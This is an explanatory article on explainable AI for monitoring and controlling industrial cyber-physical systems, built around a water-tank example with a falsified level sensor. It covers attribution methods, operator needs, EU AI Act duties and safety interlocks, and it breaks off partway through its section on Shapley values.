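# Explainable AI for cyber-physical systems: what explanations can and cannot do for control and monitoring

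## AI in physical systems and what an explanation of it can be about

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on a physical process, usually in a feedback loop. Examples include waterworks, power grids, factories and driverless cars. Many now contain machine-learning models, which raise alarms, predict when a part will wear out, and sometimes choose the control actions. Such a model computes its output from a large set of fitted numbers, and people can learn very little from those numbers about why it produced a particular output. Explainable AI is the collection of methods for providing those reasons.

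### The parts of a cyber-physical system

Greer, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-Physical Systems and Internet of Things*, report that most histories credit the term "cyber-physical system" to Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation, in 2006. They compared 31 published definitions, found them largely consistent, and sorted the components of such systems into four classes. Physical components include tanks, pipes and motors. Logical components are programs and the networks between them. Transducers connect the physical and logical components. Sensors are transducers that turn a physical quantity into a number, and actuators, such as pumps and motorised valves, are transducers that turn a command into a physical change. The fourth class is people.

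These parts form a feedback loop. The sensor measures the process, a controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command, the actuator carries out the command, and the sensor measures the result. In industry the controller is often a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that repeats a fixed set of rules many times a second. The operator, who watches and steers the process, sees measurements, actuator states and alarms on a screen. Those measurements usually come from the same sensors that feed the controller, so one bad sensor can give both the controller and the operator wrong readings.

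Engineers call industrial control systems of this kind operational technology. In its 2023 security guide, NIST, the US standards institute, uses that term for all programmable equipment that interacts with the physical environment, including building automation and transport systems.

The Internet of Things (IoT) covers connected devices such as thermostats and cameras. Greer and colleagues compared 30 definitions of IoT and found that the recent ones are largely interchangeable with definitions of cyber-physical systems. The important difference for explanation is the data. An alarm about a connected device often comes from its network traffic, which doesn't directly measure temperature or pressure. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat that has begun to contact unfamiliar outside services.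 An administrator can use that description much more easily than a high weight on a numbered traffic feature.

### Where the AI sits

In December 2025, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and partner agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which describes how AI is used at each layer of a plant. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or balance loads. One layer up, models search the plant's measurements for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. At the site level, models predict maintenance needs from stored records and recommend actions. Language models are mostly used in the business network, further from the equipment.

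Physical systems also use AI for perception. *Building Trust in AI-Driven Decision Making for Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Mhapsekar, Umrani and colleagues, 2024) describes drones whose image-recognition networks find flooded areas, and factory systems that separate defective products from sound ones.

In direct control, the most delicate case, a learned policy (a rule that turns the measured state into an action) operates the actuators itself. CISA advises caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and recommends limiting such control where no human is in the loop.

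### A tank that overflows

Most of what follows uses the example of a water tank two metres high with a base of 0.1 square metres. A level sensor L measures the height of the water. An inlet valve V lets in 20 litres a minute when it is open. An outflow meter F measures the flow through a pipe at the bottom. This outflow increases with depth and is 10√*h* litres a minute when the water is *h* metres deep. The controller's only rule is to open V when L falls to 0.8 metres and close it when L reaches 1.2 metres, so in normal operation F stays between about 9 and 11 litres a minute.

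Now suppose an attacker tampers with L while the tank is filling, so that L keeps reading 0.9 metres. The controller never receives the reading that would make it close V. The real level passes 1.2 metres after three minutes, and the tank overflows after fourteen. Throughout, the operator's screen shows a level of 0.9 metres and an open valve, neither of which is unusual.

The figures are invented, but the scenario is standard. *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) analyses nearly the same attack on SWaT, a six-stage water-treatment testbed. An attacker holds the feed tank's level reading at a low value, so the controller leaves the inflow pump running and the tank overflows while the display looks normal.

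### Three questions about one alarm

The tank could also have an anomaly detector, a model trained on normal operation that raises an alarm when measurements depart from its predictions. This detector predicts the outflow from the level reading L and raises an alarm when the measured outflow F differs from the prediction by more than 2 litres a minute. With L at 0.9, it predicts 9.5 litres a minute. The real outflow rises with the real level and triggers the alarm when it passes 11.5 litres a minute, after about four and a half minutes.

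The model raised the alarm because F was 2 litres above the prediction. We can divide this gap between the two readings. F has risen by 1.5 from its typical value of 10, and L, which is below its typical value of 1.0, has lowered the prediction by 0.5. F therefore accounts for three quarters of the alarm and L for one quarter, which correctly describes the detector.

The fault in the plant is in L, and the flow meter F is working correctly. An operator who mistakes the explanation of the detector for a diagnosis of the plant will send a technician to F while the water rises.

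An explanation that is true of the detector can lead to harm as well as wasted time. The detector would not have raised the alarm if F had stayed below 11.5, and an operator can keep F below that value by throttling the outlet pipe. This stops the alarm but makes the tank overflow sooner.

The explanation points to F because of how this detector models the plant. For the same plant and the same fault, a detector that predicted the level from the valve and the outflow would have its error at L, and its explanation would point to the right component. Because an explanation of a model depends on the model, there is reason not to treat it as a diagnosis without further argument.

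The operator should next close valve V by hand and check the level with something other than sensor L. Knowing that L is at fault helps, but the operator also needs to know whether V has a manual override and what happens downstream when the water stops. Closing V may be the right move even before anyone has settled the diagnosis.

The literature does not always keep these questions apart. Evangelatos and colleagues do. They object that GNNExplainer, a well-known tool for models built on networks of connected variables, explains the trained model rather than the process that produced the data. Their alternative assigns each state of the plant an "energy", low for normal states and high for abnormal ones, and scores each variable by its influence on that energy. They concede that the scores do not show the direction of cause, which has to be worked out from the control logic and the order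 of events. *ASTRO* (2026), which is less careful about the distinction, applies SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to a water-plant detector under attack. The attacked level sensors and the pumps connected to them scored highest, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the model had located the attack. But the evidence is a single plot, and a reader who did not already know the target could not have told from it whether to inspect a sensor or a pump.

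*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes a system that monitors fatigue in factory workers. SHAP identified chest angular velocity and maximum heart rate as the dominant predictors. A data scientist can interpret that result, but it includes no instructions for what to do next on the shop floor.

A definition from 2019 helps keep the questions separate. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) collects the results of a January 2019 research meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, on software that can explain itself in cars, robots and industrial plants. One working group proposed that a representation of some information is an explanation of X for a target group if and only if processing it makes any representative member of the group understand X. So a request to "explain the alarm" is incomplete until we know whether X is the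 detector's output or the state of the tank.

The definition also separates the information from its presentation. The group's example is a navigation system that routes a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a report of an accident. The message log explains the detour to an engineer, but a driver needs a symbol on the map. Participants who discussed testing added a goal to the definition so that they could measure an explanation by what its recipient achieves with it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses a related scheme in which the context, including time, is part of the specification.

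The word "understand" is the weak point. The working group reasonably left its meaning to psychology, but as a result nobody can establish that something is an explanation just by inspecting it.

### Kinds of explanation, and how to judge them

Most published explanations for these systems take one of the following forms, shown here for the tank.

- An attribution scores each input by its contribution to the output: three quarters F, one quarter L.
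- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change: no alarm if F had stayed below 11.5.
- A similar past case sets the present readings beside an earlier incident, say one in which the level sensor stuck.
- An interpretable model is simple enough to follow directly, such as a small decision tree or the detector's own rule about a 2-litre gap.
- A text puts the matter in sentences, which today often come from a language model: "Outflow is too high for the displayed level; check L."

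An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, though *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that restrictions on its structure often reduce its performance. The other forms of explanation are usually post-hoc, meaning that software computes them afterwards for a model that nobody can read directly. Some post-hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one, and derive the explanation from the surrogate.

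"Good explanation" can mean several things. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model computed. Localisation accuracy is how often an explanation identifies the component at fault in the plant. The attribution to F is faithful but identifies the wrong component. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A text that attributes the fault to L because "level sensors often stick" may be plausible, and even right about the tank, without reporting anything the detector computed.

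Evangelatos and colleagues measure localisation with Precision@k, the share of the *k* top-ranked variables that belong to the labelled cause of an attack. They report near-perfect scores for their method on SWaT and scores close to zero for GNNExplainer. However, their method's score for the top-ranked variable is low when the system has few variables. They also ran the comparison themselves and included only one other method, so we should be cautious about the size of the gap until others have repeated the comparison.

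An explanation is timely if it arrives and is understood before the decision it should inform. The tank overflows about nine and a half minutes after the alarm, so an explanation that takes ten minutes to compute is too late to help prevent the overflow, though it can still help an investigator the next morning. Delay is also a nuisance when there is no emergency. *X-SYS* (2026) gives the example of a practitioner debugging a medical model, whose work stops while a computationally intensive explanation is generated.

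### What the physical process changes

The data are time series, and a detector typically computes each output from an input window, which is a stretch of recent measurements. A level of 0.9 metres means something different after ten minutes without movement than it does on its own. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, does not inherently account for such dependencies over time.

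Feedback spreads a disturbance because the controller responds to the bad reading and its response alters the process, so several signals soon look abnormal. In the tank, F's share of the gap grows from three quarters at the alarm to about nine tenths at the overflow, although the fault in L has not changed. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022), which studies units that regulate air flow in buildings, recommends examining the attributions from the earliest abnormal observations because later states may hide the root cause. Its attributions succeeded in 51 of 53 real failures, but the standard was lenient because identifying one signal associated with the fault was enough.

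The signals also constrain one another, which can still make a correct diagnosis possible. With V open and F at 9.5, more than 10 litres a minute must stay in the tank, so the level should rise by about ten centimetres a minute. The open valve and the growing outflow are both consistent with a filling tank, but the constant reading of L is not. This check needs no machine learning. Two recent methods build on similar relations. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) looks for disrupted influences between sensors instead of abnormal sensors. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) learns what is normal separately for different actuator states, because a constant level is harmless when nothing flows but alarming when V is open.

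Finally, the physical process continues while an AI system computes its output. CISA warns that AI systems may miss a plant's strict timing requirements. These requirements differ greatly between sectors and matter most where the AI helps control the process.

### What the surveys found missing

Hoenig, Roy and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explainable AI for Cyber-Physical Systems* that most current uses of AI in these systems are not explainable at all. Surveys have found similar faults in the explanations that do exist. For *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jha (2021) reviewed 120 articles selected from 900 search results. Many stressed that the physical context matters, but the methods mostly left it out. The displays, often heat maps laid over a time series, were hard to understand, and users could not act on them.

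*Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems*, a 2024 survey, found that research concentrated on predictive maintenance and fault diagnosis and rarely covered process control. Most explanations were attributions from SHAP or from LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around one prediction. These explanations were weak at providing real-time insight and recommendations for immediate decisions, and researchers rarely tailored them to machine operators, engineers or managers.

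These are judgements about published methods, and a survey of papers cannot establish how well operators would do with better methods. CISA and its partners encourage plant owners to explore interpretable models and explanation tools, but note that these tools were designed to help AI developers and that it is an open question whether they would be adequate in a plant.

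## Deciding who needs an explanation, of what, and by when

Whether an explanation tool is good enough for a plant depends on what people there have to do with its output. The work therefore starts before anyone chooses a method, with a requirement sheet that records who will receive the explanation, which decision it should inform, what it has to explain, and when it is needed.

### Six recipients of one alarm

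For the tank with the false level reading, the entries might be these:

| Recipient | Decision | Thing to be explained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Close valve V, or let the tank go on filling | Whether the displayed level can be right | Minutes, including the time needed to act |
| Field operator | What to check on site, and which valve to turn by hand | Which reading is in doubt, and where an independent check is possible | The same few minutes |
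| Maintenance engineer | Repair, recalibrate or replace sensor L | How L came to give a false reading | Before the tank returns to automatic control |
| Security analyst | Isolate part of the network, or treat the event as an ordinary fault | Whether somebody changed the reading, and what else they could reach | Minutes to hours, while an attacker may still be active |
| Model developer | Retrain the detector, move its threshold, or leave it alone | How the detector computed its output from L and F | The next version of the model |
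| Accident investigator | What to name as the cause, and what to recommend | The order of events, including what the operator's screen showed | Weeks or months, if the records survive |

Only the developer's main question is about the detector. The attribution of three quarters to F and one quarter to L answers that question. The investigator may also want the attribution, to find out why the alarm came four and a half minutes after the tampering began. The other four people need to know about the tank, the sensor or the network.

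*Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of how operators respond to alarms, explains why the first row is hard. Control-room operators monitor the process, manage alarms, diagnose problems and carry out control actions. In a highly automated plant, they may spend long periods watching the automation do most of this, until an alarm suddenly makes their role critical. Their explanations have to make sense to someone who wasn't following the tank a minute earlier.

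The field operator can go and look at the equipment, which no software in the control room can do. In the international guidance on AI in operational technology, which they led, CISA and ASD's ACSC (the Australian Cyber Security Centre) recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. An explanation that identifies a suspect reading and a way to check it lets the operator do this.

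Maintenance staff can usually wait longer for an explanation. The guidance includes a fictional plan for a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, where the main risk is that the plant replaces equipment too early. An explanation that takes an hour to compute would do no harm in that case. An investigator can wait even longer, but depends on the plant having saved the right data at the time. The agencies recommend logging the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity clearly distinct from those of human users.

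### The sheet for the tank alarm

The operator has to act before the tank overflows. With L stuck at 0.9 metres, that leaves about nine and a half minutes after the alarm. The attacker could have left the operator less time by sticking L just under 1.2 metres, since the controller leaves V open as long as L stays below that level. The detector would then predict an outflow of about 10.95 litres a minute and raise no alarm until F passed 12.95. By then the real level would be 1.68 metres and rising at (20 − 10√*h*)/100 metres a minute, and the tank would overflow five minutes later.

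Suppose also that V may ignore a command from the screen, and that a field operator needs three minutes to reach it and close it by hand. Two minutes remain for computing the explanation, reading it and deciding. The completed sheet could then read:

- Recipient: the control-room operator on shift, who knows the tank well and the detector not at all.
- Decision: close V now, or leave it open.
- Thing to be explained: whether the displayed level can be right.
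- Deadline: a decision within two minutes of the alarm.
- Message: "Level reading may be false. Valve open and outflow high, but displayed level not rising. Close V, then check the level at the tank."
- Fallback: if no explanation is ready after 20 seconds, the alarm appears with the instruction to close V.
- Test: in drills with a false level reading, operators close V in time and leave the outlet pipe alone.

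The message recommends an action before anyone is certain about L. That is reasonable here because closing V by mistake does little harm. A tank at one metre takes twenty minutes to empty with V shut, so the operator has time to discover the mistake and reopen the valve. In a plant where stopping the flow damages equipment, the same sheet would need a different message and probably stronger evidence.

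Recent work on definitions supports keeping the test on the sheet. *In Terms of Explainability* defines an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding, whereas the Dagstuhl definition required it to produce that understanding. The looser wording fits how people explain things, since one message is seldom enough and the recipient can ask again. But it is a very weak requirement, because almost any true sentence about the tank contributes something. The paper proposes adding correctness to the definition, which would exclude convincing falsehoods, but a correct explanation can still leave the operator with no idea what to do.

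The same paper distinguishes the system that gives an explanation from the system being explained, and gives each its own context. In its example, Bob tries several times to order from a smart coffee machine, gives up, and later, in a different place, reads a notification about the machine on his phone. For the tank, a sheet should therefore describe both the faulty sensor and what else the operator is likely to be handling when the message arrives.

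### What practitioners say about alarms

These sheets are only as good as the knowledge of the work that goes into them, and few researchers have asked the people who do that work. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) held 18 semi-structured interviews with practitioners who protect such systems. They wanted to know why plants seldom use AI detectors that can find attacks.

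The practitioners described raising an alarm when something is abnormal, coordinating the operators' response, and analysing data afterwards to improve the alarm rules. *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), a poster on the project, divides the work into three stages. Staff set up detection before an incident, diagnose and respond during it, and manage and optimise the alarm system afterwards. AI could help at each stage, but most research on AI for these alarms has focused on the first.

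The practitioners often struggled with tasks beyond detection, especially diagnosis, because a detector only decides whether the plant as a whole looks abnormal. As Fung, Zeng and Bauer point out in *Attributions for ML-based ICS anomaly detection*, it does not identify which sensor or actuator someone manipulated. The tank has three candidates, but a treatment works has far more, and feedback will have disturbed many of them by the time anyone looks. At such a plant, a more sensitive detector on its own produces more alarms to diagnose.

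The interview study lists limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology among the obstacles to adoption, and the poster adds technical capability and regulatory requirements. Explanations can help with only some of these. They cannot help a plant train a detector on normal operation it has not recorded. To build trust, the researchers recommend interactive pilot projects in which staff can see how a model works. This seems better than making the display more persuasive, because a pilot also lets staff find out if the model is bad.

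Interviews with 18 people can show that a difficulty exists, but not how common it is. The poster describes the participants as engineers, vendors, consultants and others who deal with alarms. Some of them do not work in a control room, so a plant should still show its draft sheet to its own operators.

### Monitor, Analyze, Build, Explain

Once the sheet exists, software has to detect when an explanation is due and produce it. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a four-phase loop for this, adapted from an IBM scheme for software that reconfigures itself. In the paper's example, a car has to stop at roadworks in the opposite lane, and the driver wonders why because the road ahead looks free.

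In the Monitor phase, the software collects sensor data and controller commands, and possibly a history of earlier explanations and what the recipient did. At the roadworks, it needs the car's lane and the reply from the controller that admits cars to the narrow stretch. At the tank, it needs L, F, the state of V and the commands to V.

In the Analyze phase, the software determines whether anyone needs an explanation. The need can arise when a person asks or when the system's behaviour changes. If the behaviour changes, the software should also check for an expected cause, such as something the user just did. A gap of 2 litres a minute at the tank would need an explanation, unless a technician was testing the flow meter at the time.

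The Build phase finds the reasons and, according to the paper, is usually the greatest challenge. The software uses an explanation model, which links events to their possible causes. The simplest kind is a tree. Its root is the observed event, such as "vehicle stops", and each branch holds a possible reason, a condition that the software can check, and a sentence in plain language. Deeper branches give more detail. For the tank, the root would be "outflow too high for the displayed level". One branch would be "L reads too low", which applies if V is open and L has not changed for a minute. Another would be "F reads too high", which applies if L changes as expected from the valve's state and normal outflow.

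In the Explain phase, the software turns the result into something the recipient can use, based on a recipient model that describes the person's preferred format and level of detail. The driver learns that a car is coming through from the other side and that an emergency vehicle is waiting behind it. An engineer could get the deeper branches of the same tree.

Another component, Model Learning, updates the explanation model and the recipient model. Blumreiter and colleagues imagine a driverless car that makes an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather. If the explanation model has no entry for this, the car cannot explain the manoeuvre at the time. Experts or a learning algorithm can add the missing reason, so that the car can explain the manoeuvre later or when it happens again. The loop therefore works least well the first time something new happens, which is often when operators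 most want an explanation.

Trees of causes have the same limit because someone with inside knowledge must foresee the events and write the trees. The paper's alternative is an executable model of the system's requirements, with a reason attached to each rule. Software can run this model forward to answer questions like "What happens if...?", but it requires much more modelling. Both versions are sketches for one driving example, so the paper gives stronger evidence that the phases fit together than that drivers benefit.

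The tank alarm's explanation model is separate from the detector and describes the plant. It can therefore point the operator to L, but it would mislead a developer who used it to debug the detector.

*On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review by Akbari and Drechsler, discusses where this second model should come from. Designers can write it in advance, which makes explanations traceable to requirements but leaves them wrong wherever the design model is wrong. Software can learn it from operating data, which suits changing systems but handles rare cases poorly and makes causes hard to verify. Hybrids combine the two approaches. In one example from the review, experts supplied causal knowledge about a garage for charging electric cars, and software used a month of sensor measurements to trace a given state to its likely root causes. This hybrid still depended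 on a separate event detector, which it treated as a black box.

The review also notes that the field still needs to compare methods on explanation generation time, explanation size and users' trust. An engineer whose system must provide an explanation within two minutes cannot yet look up which method will meet that limit.

### What law and official guidance require

In the European Union, some entries on the sheet will become legal duties. The AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I covers AI in certain products that other EU safety laws regulate.

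Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends partly on its purpose. Recital 55 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The tank's detector could therefore be high-risk if the water company relies on it to prevent overflows, but could fall outside the category if the company uses it only to find intruders.

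Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the water company. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explanation techniques among the practices that can help providers comply. But Article 13 prescribes no particular technique and sets no time limit for an explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* cites an analysis by Walke and colleagues, which found it difficult to derive specific metrics from the Act's rules because they are so abstract.

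Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, guard against over-reliance, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Halting safely needs thought in a physical process, because switching off the tank's detector does not close V.

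Neither article applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For Annex III systems, which include those in critical infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products under Annex I, it is now 2 August 2028. The amending law also changes the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer that puts AI into a machine should check both laws before relying on the 2028 date.

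The amended text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page for *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excepts systems under point 2 of Annex III, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* identifies as the safety components in infrastructure described above. The exception depends on how the system is used, so a water company that screens job applicants with a high-risk system is not exempt for that use.

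Removing the exception would do little for the operator, because Article 86 protects people affected by a decision, such as a household that loses its water supply. An operator who needs to understand an alarm would still have to rely on Articles 13 and 14.

The guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners is voluntary, but it applies more directly to control rooms. The agencies list lack of explainability among the risks of AI in a plant because it makes errors hard to diagnose and correct and can lengthen recovery after a failure. They want operators to request clear documentation, included with AI outputs, of how the system reached them. They also advise plants to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products and let the plant decide when to disable them. This advice is directly relevant to the low trust that Fung and colleagues found.

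The agencies hold that humans remain responsible for functional safety. If AI only makes recommendations, they suggest putting these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it updates control logic, they want points at which a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds or independent sensors. The agencies doubt whether current explanation tools are adequate for plants, so a company could fully follow their advice on explainability and still have explanations that its operators cannot use. Their advice on thresholds and independent sensors does not depend on those tools.

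### When another safeguard serves better

Such oversight assumes that a person has time to act. With the tank, that person has two minutes to decide in the worst case, which is tight but feasible. A car that brakes for a pedestrian finishes braking before its driver could read a sentence. An explanation may still help an engineer afterwards, but it comes too late to prevent an accident.

A safety interlock, a device that forces a process into a safe state when it reaches a set limit, can prevent the overflow. At the tank, this could be a float switch at 1.6 metres, wired to its own shut-off valve on the inlet, with no connection to L or to the controller. With L stuck at 0.9 metres, the switch would stop the inflow eight minutes after the tampering began and six minutes before the overflow. With L stuck just below 1.2 metres, it would act before the detector raised its alarm. The interlock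 works without anyone understanding what has gone wrong, but someone must test the switch regularly because a float can jam too.

A simpler model may also remove the need for a separate explanation. When V is open, the level should rise at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the tank. A rule that raises the alarm when the displayed rise differs from the expected rise by more than ten centimetres would do so after about one minute, compared with four and a half minutes for the learned detector. The alarm could display the discrepancy. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly recommend that a plant consider whether an established capability meets its needs before it turns to AI. They also want mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and they say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety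 decisions".

The argument for learned detectors is that these safeguards miss some problems. An interlock protects only against hazards that an engineer foresaw, and the float switch would not detect a contaminated tank. Balance rules are easy to write for one tank with a known inflow but much harder to write for hundreds of connected signals, some of which nobody measures.

An operator may still need an explanation after an interlock has acted. Once the float switch has closed the inlet, the operator must decide whether to reopen it, and reopening it while L is still false starts the problem again. But a tank at 1.6 metres takes about 25 minutes to drain, so the operator has time to find out which reading is wrong, with no overflow approaching.

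## Computing an explanation for an anomaly alarm

Software can help the operator find the wrong reading by tracing the detector's error back to individual signals. The methods differ in how much access to the model they need, and most also need an example of normal operation to compare with the alarm.

### How the detector reaches an alarm

Most learned detectors for industrial plants either predict the plant's measurements or reconstruct them. A prediction-based detector computes the next values from a window of measurements. A reconstruction-based detector, often an autoencoder, compresses the window into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them. Both kinds can be trained without examples of attacks, which are rare in a plant's records and may not resemble future attacks.

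For each signal *j*, the detector compares the observed value *x*ⱼ with the expected value *x̂*ⱼ. It then averages the squared differences over all *p* signals:

- error of signal *j*: *e*ⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²
- total error: *E* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₚ) / *p*

The detector raises an alarm when *E* exceeds a threshold. Fung and colleagues gave their neural networks windows of 50 time steps and set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of the error on normal data held out from training. At one output per second, the error would still exceed such a threshold for about 43 seconds in a day of normal operation.

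Signals come in different units, so engineers rescale them before training. Otherwise, the signals with the largest numbers would dominate *E*. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025), Dahm, Theos and colleagues rescaled every signal to run from 0 to 1 for a monitor on Purdue University's research reactor.

The input window of a prediction-based detector does not include the newest reading. If a sensor jumps, its prediction error is large at once, but the window still holds only normal readings. An explanation method that scores only the readings in the window therefore has no abnormal reading to identify. An autoencoder avoids this problem because its input includes the suspect reading.

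### Ranking signals by their own error

The explanation that takes the least computation is a list of the signals sorted by *e*ⱼ. It can be computed from the expected and observed values alone, without running the model again or knowing its parameters.

The ranking is right only if the model predicts the faulty component's reading worst. The tank detector described earlier predicts only the outflow F, so its ranking can contain only F. A detector that predicts every signal can rank them all, but a false level reading in its input window can still worsen its predictions for the other signals. Fung and colleagues found that the ranking often misses the manipulated component.

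### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the total error would change if one input changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. A saliency map lists these values for all inputs. Fung and colleagues also multiply each one by the input's own value:

saliency of input *j* = *x*ⱼ × ∂*E*/∂*x*ⱼ

The method is fast because backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, can compute all the derivatives in a single backward pass. But it needs access to the model's parameters, which is called white-box access.

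Raw derivatives depend on the units. In the tank, the gap between the measured and the predicted outflow is F − 10√L. When L is 0.9 metres, the derivative of this gap is 1 with respect to F in litres per minute and about −5.3 with respect to L in metres. L appears to matter about five times as much as F, but only because a metre is a large change in this tank. With the level in centimetres, F would appear to matter about 19 times as much as L. Rescaling the variables makes the comparison more reasonable, but the ranking then depends on the scale the engineer chose.

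Derivatives can also vanish when units inside a network saturate. As *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) describes, a small change in an important input then has no effect, so the input scores zero.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by starting from a reference input *x*′, also called a baseline, which stands for normal operation. The method follows the straight line from *x*′ to the observed input *x* and averages the derivatives along it:

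IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × average of ∂*E*/∂*x*ⱼ between *x*′ and *x*

The scores add up to *E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*′), so each one is a share of the rise in error. With the typical state as the reference, the formula splits the tank's gap into 1.5 for F and 0.5 for L, as before. The method relies on the model behaving sensibly at every point on the line, including points the plant never reaches.

Two variants add sampling. Expected gradients draw many references from normal data, and SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input. Fung and colleagues suspect that adding noise helps less with plant data than with photographs, because the relations between a plant's signals are more exact than those between pixels.

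### Local surrogates

LIME needs only black-box access to the model, meaning that it sends inputs and records outputs without using the model's parameters. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) analyses a version that uses about 1,000 copies.

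LIME assumes that the model is close to linear near the input and that the inputs can vary independently. Both assumptions are doubtful in a plant. An altered copy of the tank's data might combine an open valve and a low outflow with a falling level, which is physically impossible. The detector's training data contained no such state, so its output there may be arbitrary, but LIME still fits its line to that output.

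LEMNA, which Guo and colleagues developed to explain malware classifiers and similar security tools, relaxes both assumptions. It fits a mixture of several linear models, which can approximate a curved boundary, and takes the coefficients from the best-fitting one. It also applies a fused lasso penalty, which discourages large differences between the coefficients of neighbouring inputs. This suits successive readings from one sensor, which are usually related, but is less suitable for neighbouring columns, because a plant's database may list its sensors in an arbitrary order.

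### From one output to many errors

The libraries for LIME and SHAP are designed for a model with a single output. A fault classifier fits this design because it computes one score for each known fault, and the user can explain the score of the predicted fault. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) applies integrated gradients and SHAP in this way to a classifier for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, and averages the scores over the first 100 samples after a disturbance.

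An anomaly detector has an error for every signal, and researchers have reduced these to one number in different ways. For LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, Fung and colleagues explained only the output with the highest error, which is simple but discards all the other errors. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) repeats the calculation for several of the highest-error signals, so the user receives a separate list of contributing inputs for each.

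The software can instead explain the total error. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model for computer network anomaly* (2021) does this with SHAP. For one attack, the total error was 0.731 and the SHAP base value was 0.025, so SHAP divided the difference of 0.706 among the inputs. The result is compact, but it no longer shows which signal's error each input increased.

Explaining a single signal has a less obvious problem. Idé and Abe consider a model that predicts a value *y* from inputs *x*. They prove that LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values are "deviation-agnostic", meaning that when these methods explain the difference *f*(*x*) − *y*, they give the inputs the same scores whatever *y* is. The observed value is a constant in the calculation, so it drops out of every derivative and cancels in every subtraction. In the tank, the current value of L lowers the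 predicted outflow by 0.5 litres a minute compared with a typical L, whether F reads 9.5, which is normal, or 15, which would be alarming.

One remedy is to score F as an input too, as in the division of the tank's gap. Another is to explain the squared error, whose derivative, 2(*f* − *y*) × ∂*f*/∂*x*, grows with the deviation. For a single signal, squaring the error multiplies every input's derivative by the same number, so their ranking by size stays the same. Squaring makes a real difference only in a total over many signals, where badly predicted signals count for more.

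### Shapley values and SHAP

A Shapley value is a way of sharing out a joint result, taken from game theory. Here the players are the signals and the result is the anomaly score. Let *v*(S) be the score when only the signals in a set S take their observed values and normal values stand in for the rest. If S contains *n* of the *p* signals, the share of signal *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [*n*! (*p* − *n* − 1)! / *p*!] × [*v*(S with *j*) − *v*(S)]

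where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out *j*. This is the same as adding the signals one at a time, noting how much each raises the score, and averaging over every possible order.

Suppose the tank has a second detector, which predicts L, F and the valve state V from a window of all three. The following scores are invented. Each is the score for a set of signals when the signals outside the set take the normal values that best fit those inside it.

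| Signals at their observed values | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| L | 1 |
| V | 0 |
| F | 2 |
| L and V | 4 |
| L and F | 4 |
| V and F | 2 |
| L, V and F | 6 |

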